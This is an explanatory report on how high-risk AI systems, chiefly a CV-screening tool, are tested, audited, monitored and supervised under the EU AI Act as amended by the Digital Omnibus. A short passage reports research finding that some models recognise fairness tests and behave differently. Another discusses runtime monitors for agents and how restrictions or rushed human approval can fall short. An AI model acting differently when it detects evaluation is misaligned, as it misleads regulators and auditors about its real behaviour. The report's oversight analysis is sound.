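A system's behaviour can also change when nobody has modified it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second system uses the first one's estimate to set its alarm threshold. An update that makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients could make the second less reliable, because the second system's developers tested it with the old estimates. The same could happen to the CV-screening system if an employer replaced the software that converts scanned CVs into text.

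The Act also has no general test of whether two systems on sale at the same time are the same. If two firms sell the CV-screening software under different names and an authority finds a fault in one product, the authority has to decide whether the other needs correcting too. Ferrario's comparison could help the authority decide, but only if both firms recorded their purpose, measures and results in a comparable way.

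### What if another company built the model?

Many providers build high-risk systems on a general-purpose model that they did not train. Under Article 25, what they can learn about the model depends on what they bought.

Like the employer in the earlier chatbot example, a company that turns a general-purpose assistant into a tool for ranking applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the assistant's developer must cooperate with it. The European Parliament and Council spelled out in the Digital Omnibus what this includes. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the developer must, where relevant:

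- supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance with the provider's duties
- inform the new provider about known limitations and failure modes
- give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The second item could save a lot of testing. If the developer knows that its assistant tends to overlook information in the middle of long documents, the hiring company can test ten-page CVs instead of discovering the problem through a complaint.

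If the company instead builds its own system and buys only a model or another component, paragraph 4 requires the two firms to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the company, as provider, needs to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish their models under an open licence. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms, which could help a small hiring company that would otherwise have to accept whatever a large supplier offers.

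#### The opt-out

The developer of the assistant does not have to cooperate if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The hiring company would then have all the duties of a provider but no right under paragraph 2 to the documentation. Read literally, the opt-out does not apply to paragraph 4, so a supplier could not use it to avoid the written agreement. The hiring company's rights may therefore depend on whether it bought a "system" or a "model", and an online service can be hard to classify as one or the other.

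There is a good case for the opt-out. Without it, a chatbot developer might have to prepare documents for uses it had warned against, and open its product to anyone who ignored the warning. The hiring company can choose a more cooperative supplier, and can still test the finished product. A miss rate measured on 2,000 applicants covers the whole system, whoever trained the model. But the company would not learn about known failure modes, and might not hear about updates. It would still be responsible for both. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains, for agents, that the provider of a system must account for the model's limitations in its own risk assessment.

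Article 25 does not say how clear the exclusion has to be. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other materials point to high-risk uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) interprets this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and notes that many developers advertise their products for recruitment. If authorities applied the same standard to Article 25, those developers could not rely on the exclusion. But the guidelines are about Article 6, so it is unclear whether the standard extends to Article 25.

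Sources also disagree about who the provider is when an employee simply uses a general-purpose agent to filter applications. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a study of agent safety, concludes that the duties fall on the agent's provider. But if the agent was not already high-risk, Article 25 suggests that the provider is whoever changed its purpose, which would be the employer. CERRE finds the employer's position unclear if staff only use an assistant to summarise or compare CVs, and warns that a low threshold would turn many users into providers. (Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series that includes CERRE's paper.) Until someone settles this, the agent's provider and the employer may each assume that the other has done the testing.

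### How can anyone test an open-ended system?

If a system only gives each CV a score, a tester can compare that score with a correct answer. Suppose the company adds a feature that summarises each applicant, and later an agent that answers applicants' emails and books interviews. No tester could list every email the agent might receive, or every acceptable reply.

Sampling still works for the summaries. The tester could have the system summarise 500 typical CVs and ask two people to mark every invented or missing qualification. This gives an error rate with the usual sampling error. That rate provides little evidence about how the system summarises unusual CVs, so the tester should add a set of difficult ones, such as CVs that mix two languages, and report those results separately.

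Agents are harder to test because they choose their own steps. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that an agent may take different steps each time it does the same task, and that a task can take from a handful of steps to thousands. If an agent chooses between ten actions at each of six steps, there are a million possible sequences.

A breach may also result from a sequence of steps that are each permitted. Suppose an applicant emails to move an interview because of a hospital appointment. The agent is allowed to read the email and to write notes for the hiring manager. If it copies the reason into the notes, it discloses health information to the person who decides on the application. A tester who checked the email tool and the notes tool separately would miss the breach.

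Scenario tests can find such problems. The tester sets up a fictional applicant, mailbox and calendar, runs the agent many times and checks what it did as well as what it wrote. *Boiling the Frog* extends this approach to conversations of several turns, since a single request may not reveal how an agent behaves later. But scenarios cover only the situations the tester thought of.

These tests are much more informative if the system logs every step with its input and output. The tester can then see that the agent passed on the health information even when its reply to the applicant was faultless, and count how often this happened in 200 runs.

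Kaptein and colleagues propose using the same records to control the agent while it works. Before each step, separate software would check the proposed action against everything the agent has done so far. It could, for example, block a note to the hiring manager that repeats an applicant's medical details. The provider could then test whether the block works instead of having to predict every choice the agent might make. This is probably the best answer to the problem of endless inputs, but the paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Someone must also think of each rule in advance, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a restriction can push an agent towards steps that nobody anticipated. They consider human approval an incomplete solution too, because a reviewer who receives too many requests may approve them without reading them.

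Some recent models can also distinguish a test from real use. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found this for the more obvious fairness tests. Good test results may therefore overstate how well a system will behave in real use.

### What does a strong evidence file contain?

An auditor can deal with many of these problems if the provider has kept the right records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to undergo systematic, independent evaluation against set standards. Auditability depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs. A system can be auditable even if nobody can fully explain how its model reaches a decision.

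Buscemi and colleagues offer a structure for such a file. They divide the Act's obligations for high-risk systems into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, and list 66 ways to verify them. They classify each method as a control or a test of behaviour, and record whether it applies to the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

The list classifies only 13 of its 66 controls as tests. A provider could therefore complete most of the list and still have little evidence of how its system behaves. The controls are still useful because they show who did what, when, and to which version. Without them, an auditor could not tell whether a good test result applies to the product on sale.

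Buscemi and colleagues apply the list to software that the Swedish truck manufacturer Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. Some entries in their table describe completed work, such as tests with simulated attacks. Others are instructions, for example to monitor changes in the vehicle's network traffic over time. They say the file should include the detection rate but do not give one. The case is a good example of how to plan an evidence file, but it does not show whether the software works.

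#### One claim, from requirement to record

A file is easier to check if it is organised around specific claims. *Actionable Meta-Requirements* describes an audit as judging the evidence against a specified claim, a defined scope and set criteria. The CV-screening company might claim that version 4.2, with a cut-off of 50 points or lower, leaves out fewer than 5% of qualified applicants for nursing, warehouse and office jobs in Poland and Spain. The table uses a test result from an earlier example to show what could support this claim.

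| Part of the file | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Article 15 on accuracy, and Article 9 on thresholds set in advance | Whether the claim addresses a legal duty |
| Threshold | A dated decision that the upper confidence bound must be below 5%, with reasons | Whether the company set it before the test |
| Test cases | 2,000 qualified applicants, how recruiters judged them, and a comparison with the training data | Whether the cases are new and resemble real applicants |
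| Result | 80 missed, or 4.0%, with an upper bound of 4.8% | Whether the result meets the threshold |
| Raw records | The score for every CV, the signed report, and reports of earlier failed tests | Whether the figures add up, and how many attempts the company made |
| Version | Identifiers for the software, the language model and its instructions | Whether employers use the same system |
| Supplier | The written agreement, known failure modes and a promise to announce updates | Whether the model may have changed |
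| Outside check | 100 of the CVs, run through an employer's normal account | Whether employers get the same scores |
| Expiry | A new test after a change of model, country or type of job | Whether the result is still valid |

The claim remains valid for any cut-off below 50, because lowering the cut-off can only add people to the shortlist and so cannot increase the miss rate. It does not cover an employer that raises the cut-off to 60. It also does not cover engineering jobs, applicants in Germany or differences between men and women, each of which would need separate evidence.

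The weakest entry is probably the recruiters' judgement of who is qualified, because every figure below it depends on that judgement. A careful company would report how often the recruiters disagreed and recalculate the miss rate using only the CVs on which they agreed. If the recalculated rate were 7%, the claim would be in doubt despite the size of the test.

A complete file can also be false. An authority could check the results by asking the company to rerun version 4.2 on the stored CVs and seeing whether it misses roughly the same 80 people. This requires the company to keep the old version and the CVs, as far as data protection law allows. The company also needs access to the old language model, so nobody can repeat the test if the supplier has withdrawn that model.

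## How is behaviour checked once the system is in use?

The CV-screening company's test result stops being valid when the model, the country or the type of job changes, so someone has to notice these changes. The company built the software, but employers see how it treats real applicants, so the Act requires automatic logs, monitoring by the employer, and a plan for the company, as provider, to collect and analyse the resulting data.

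These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for new hiring systems. The European Union's *Article 73*, on incident reports, still lists a start date of 2 August 2026 because the Digital Omnibus did not postpone that chapter of the Act. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start later. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, therefore also gives December 2027 for incident reports.

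### Logs and the employer's duties

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the stadium software. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the software searched, which images produced a match, and who verified the result.

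For CV screening, the provider decides what to log. A useful log would contain the software version, the score, the cut-off and the recruiter's decision. If it contained only the score, nobody could find out later whether recruiters ever overrode the system.

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the employer to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's intended purpose. That period must be at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months may be too short in hiring. If an applicant rejected in January learns of a suspicious pattern in September, the logs may already have been deleted.

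Article 26 also requires the employer to follow the instructions for use, to ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, and to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. Because the provider writes those instructions, it influences what employers look for. Recruiters told to review 20 rejected CVs a month will gather more evidence about the system's behaviour than recruiters told to check that the service is running.

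If the employer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. It must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider. But an employer that reports discrimination may be reporting its own unlawful decisions, which gives it a reason not to look closely for discrimination.

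Applicants are another source of information. The employer must tell them that it uses the system, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authority under Article 85, but a rejected applicant can describe only their own case.

### The provider's monitoring plan

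Article 72 requires the provider to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its life, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. The data must allow the provider to check whether the system still meets the Act's technical requirements. The provider must also use what it learns in its risk management, and correct or withdraw a system that no longer complies.

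The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider has to write it before selling the system. For the CV-screening system, a good plan would name the figures the provider will track, the employers that will supply them, the limits that trigger a review, and the person who can suspend the product. The provider also needs contracts that oblige employers to send the data, because Article 72 says only that deployers "may" provide it.

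The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus removed that power and instead requires the Commission to issue guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. In the recitals, the legislators argue that the EU should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and that providers need flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. The data to be monitored also differs greatly between systems such as insulin pumps and hiring tools.

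A binding template could have required every provider of hiring software to report a few comparable figures, such as the number of rejected CVs it had rechecked. An authority that received 30 plans could then have quickly seen which ones left this out. The guidance is also due awkwardly late, only three months before the first plans must be ready. A voluntary template may still become the norm because providers that use it have less to explain, but those with the weakest monitoring have the most reason to write their own.

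### Detecting a change

Suppose the CV-screening system has an error rate of 4%, and each week recruiters recheck a random sample of 400 of its decisions. They should find about 16 errors, but the number will vary by chance. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, separates this ordinary variation from a real change. A common upper limit is three standard deviations above the expected rate:

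limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.04 + 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96/400) ≈ 0.069

The limit is about 6.9%, or 27.8 errors, so 28 errors in a week trigger a review. The table shows how this rule performs if the true error rate stays the same or rises.

| True error rate | Expected errors per week | Chance of a review in any week | Average wait for a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (no change) | 16 | 0.3% | Almost six years |
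| 5% | 20 | 5% | 21 weeks |
| 6% | 24 | 23% | 4 weeks |
| 8% | 32 | 79% | 1 week |

The chart quickly detects a doubling of the error rate but is slow to detect a small rise. The company can also add up the results for each quarter to catch small rises. With 5,200 decisions in a quarter, the limit falls to about 4.8%, and a true error rate of 5% would trigger a review nearly three times out of four.

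A problem in one group may barely change the overall error rate. If 40 of the 400 decisions concern applicants with foreign degrees, and their error rate triples to 12%, the expected total number of errors rises only from 16 to about 19. The company would need a separate chart for this group, with a larger sample of its decisions.

A review also has to find out what changed. The company can rerun the CVs from its original test. If the scores differ, the software has changed, perhaps because a supplier updated the language model. If the scores are the same, the applicants or the way employers use the system may have changed.

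#### When nobody learns the right answer

The control chart works only if someone finds out which decisions were wrong. This can take months for people the employer hires, and their performance also depends on their manager and the job. For rejected applicants, usually no one finds out. An employer notices when an unsuitable person reaches an interview, but not when a good applicant gets a low score and finds work elsewhere.

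The errors the employer does see can therefore be misleading. If there are far more qualified applicants than interview slots, the system could start rejecting everyone with a foreign degree and still produce an excellent shortlist, so a chart based on interview results would show no change.

One solution is to have recruiters judge a random sample of rejected CVs without seeing the scores. In the earlier example, the system rejected 900 of 1,000 applicants, 30 of whom were qualified. A monthly sample of 200 rejected CVs would contain about seven qualified applicants, and the three-standard-deviation rule would trigger a review at 15. If the system missed 60 qualified applicants instead of 30, the sample would contain about 13, and the chance of a review would be a little over one in three each month. To detect the change more reliably, the company would have to sample more CVs or combine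 several months, and the check would still depend on the recruiters' judgement.

The company can track other signals sooner, including the distribution of scores, the share of each group that reaches the shortlist, and how often recruiters override the ranking. A sudden drop in scores for Polish CVs is a good reason to investigate, but it does not measure how often the software is wrong. The new applicants might be less qualified, or the software might be misreading a new CV format.

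### Serious incidents

Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, which is the harm most relevant to hiring.

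The provider must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The table gives the deadlines. If the provider needs more time, it may submit an incomplete report first.

| Event | Latest report after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
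| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement harms people's collective interests in several member states. If the CV-screening system discriminated against women in three countries, the company might have two days instead of 15 to report it. This is uncertain because the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions as examples of collective interests, but not equal treatment at work.

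After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, deleting a discriminatory rule as soon as it is found could destroy evidence. According to the European Commission, overwriting training data or modifying log files may also count as such an alteration. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report and, if fundamental rights are involved, inform the bodies that protect them.

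The AI Act narrows reporting duties in some sectors to avoid duplicate reports. Under the Act, makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law covers other incidents. In *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the law firm A&O Shearman gives a similar example from banking, where discriminatory loan approvals would require a separate report under the Act.

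#### Which breaches of rights count?

In its draft, the European Commission counts a system as malfunctioning if it performs worse than its documentation states. If the CV-screening company stated a miss rate of 4% and the true rate rose to 10%, that would be a malfunction, but the company would have to report it only if it led, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms. One of the draft's examples of indirect harm is recruitment software that rejects highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, where the employer considers only those who pass this first check.

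The draft then limits reports to breaches that significantly interfere with fundamental rights "on a large scale". The Act does not contain this condition, and its definition uses the word "serious" for the other harms but not for these breaches. The European Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. The concern is reasonable, but the draft gives no figure for "large scale". It lists software that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender as reportable, but does not make clear whether a provider must report software that takes three points off candidates' scores on the same grounds.

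The guidance was due by 2 August 2025, and the Commission published the draft that September. The final version had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed progress after the Omnibus was published in July 2026, so the condition could still change. Even final guidance would not override the Act.

#### Discrimination without an incident

Gradual discrimination may never lead to a report, because no single event reveals it. Suppose 50 employers use the system, and each receives 20 applications a year from minority applicants. The system shortlists 30% of other applicants but only 20% of this group, although they are equally qualified. Each employer shortlists about four of them instead of six, which could easily be chance. Across all 50, the system shortlists about 200 instead of 300, which is very unlikely to be chance.

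Only the provider is well placed to add up these results, but it may not know who belongs to the minority. Employers could collect this information under Article 4a and send totals to the provider, though totals for such small groups might identify people. The deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of it, and a provider that never compares groups may never become aware. That provider would probably be breaching its monitoring duty, but an authority would have to inspect the monitoring plan to find out.

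### What authorities can demand

Article 74, which the Omnibus left unchanged, gives authorities a right to full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and test data, where relevant and necessary for their task. They can use this right without waiting for a report, and the provider may have to grant access remotely.

An authority can also test the product itself. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance allows it to obtain samples under a cover identity, and Article 74 of the AI Act allows it to do so remotely. Officials could open an account as a fictional employer, submit 300 pairs of CVs and compare the scores. The provider could not easily give them special results, because it would not know who they were. This is probably the best opportunity under the Act for an independent behavioural audit of hiring software, though authorities are not required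 to carry one out.

The authority can get access to the source code only as a last resort. It must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system complies. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. The code may be of little help in explaining a fault that lies in what the model learned. Article 74 does not mention the model's parameters, although a notified body can get access to them under Annex VII.

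If the system runs on another company's general-purpose model, the provider may not have the information the authority wants. Article 75(3) then allows the authority to ask the AI Office to obtain it. Within 30 days, the AI Office must pass on the information it considers relevant.

Authorities need enough staff to use these powers. The Future of Privacy Forum listed only five member states (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) that had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for the Act. Three more were awaiting a final national decision. Others may have made progress since.

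#### Tests for fundamental-rights bodies

Equality bodies and data protection authorities often know more about discrimination than a product-safety authority does. Article 77 gives such bodies access to documents kept under the Act. Since the Omnibus, they request these documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or employer if necessary. According to the recitals, these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to approach a company directly.

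If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has breached fundamental-rights law, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. The Omnibus did not change this paragraph of the Act. The authority must arrange the test within a reasonable time, which the Act does not define, and closely involve the body that asked for it. An equality body that had received 40 complaints about the CV-screening system could use this power to have its paired applications run, but it would first have to show that the documents were insufficient.

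#### Do the testing facilities exist?

A national authority may not have the engineers or data to test an AI system. Article 84 of the AI Act therefore requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". These would test systems for authorities, develop new test methods and give independent technical advice. Under Recital 152, they should reinforce the capacities of member states.

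As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the Commission has designated any shared testing facilities, and the article sets no deadline. The EU co-funds "testing and experimentation facilities" for AI in fields such as healthcare and farming, but these mainly help companies develop products. One of them could perhaps take on the role if it were independent enough of the companies it serves. Without a shared facility, each authority would have to build its own collection of test CVs or hire a laboratory.

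### Systems under the AI Office

The AI Office replaces the national authority for the systems it supervises. It would supervise the CV-screening system if the system's provider, or a company in the same group, had also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The European Parliament and Council excluded some systems built on a provider's own model from the AI Office's supervision, including those related to regulated products and those used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice.

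The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, and the Omnibus specified and extended them. It can inspect premises, take copies of data, seal records, and order a company to keep documents and give access to its AI systems. It can also appoint outside auditors. With these powers, the AI Office could audit a system's behaviour thoroughly, but it may choose to rely on documents instead.

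Serious incidents with these systems are also reported to the AI Office. An employer outside the provider's group that uses the software stays under national supervision. If a ranking is unfair partly because of the model and partly because of the employer's settings, two authorities will have to investigate. A national authority that suspects the provider can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months.

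The company can end an investigation by offering commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. For example, it might promise to test every new version on applicants from each country where it sells the system. The AI Office must publish its decisions, but these articles don't require national authorities to do the same. Some procedural rules, including those on access to files and time limits, are still missing. The Future of Life Institute commented on a draft regulation covering these in November 2026 and recommended better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

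### Fines

A company that breaches the main high-risk duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine applies to providers that sell a non-compliant system and deployers that neglect their duties under Article 26. The Omnibus extended it to breaches of the duties to cooperate under Article 25. Giving authorities false or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. According to the website Agent Liability EU, this is a separate infringement from whatever prompted the investigation.

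For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts, and the European Parliament and Council extended this rule to small mid-caps. A hiring-software company with 500 staff and a turnover of €100 million could previously be fined up to €15 million for breaching the high-risk duties, and the maximum is now €3 million. A smaller fine is less likely to ruin a growing company, but it gives the company less financial reason to test.

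The fines for hiding an incident appear to have a gap. The list of provider duties that carry the 3% fine does not include Articles 72 and 73. A provider without any monitoring or reporting procedures would breach Article 17, which is on the list, but a provider with good procedures that conceals a single incident might not. National law would then determine the penalty. This gap does not affect the companies the AI Office supervises, because the Omnibus allows the Office to impose the 3% fine on them for any breach of the Act.

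The AI Office can also impose daily payments on a company that refuses to cooperate, up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €365 million, this would be up to €50,000 a day.

Member states decide whether and to what extent authorities can fine public bodies. A city that develops its own welfare model, as Amsterdam did, could therefore break the same rules as a private provider without paying a fine.
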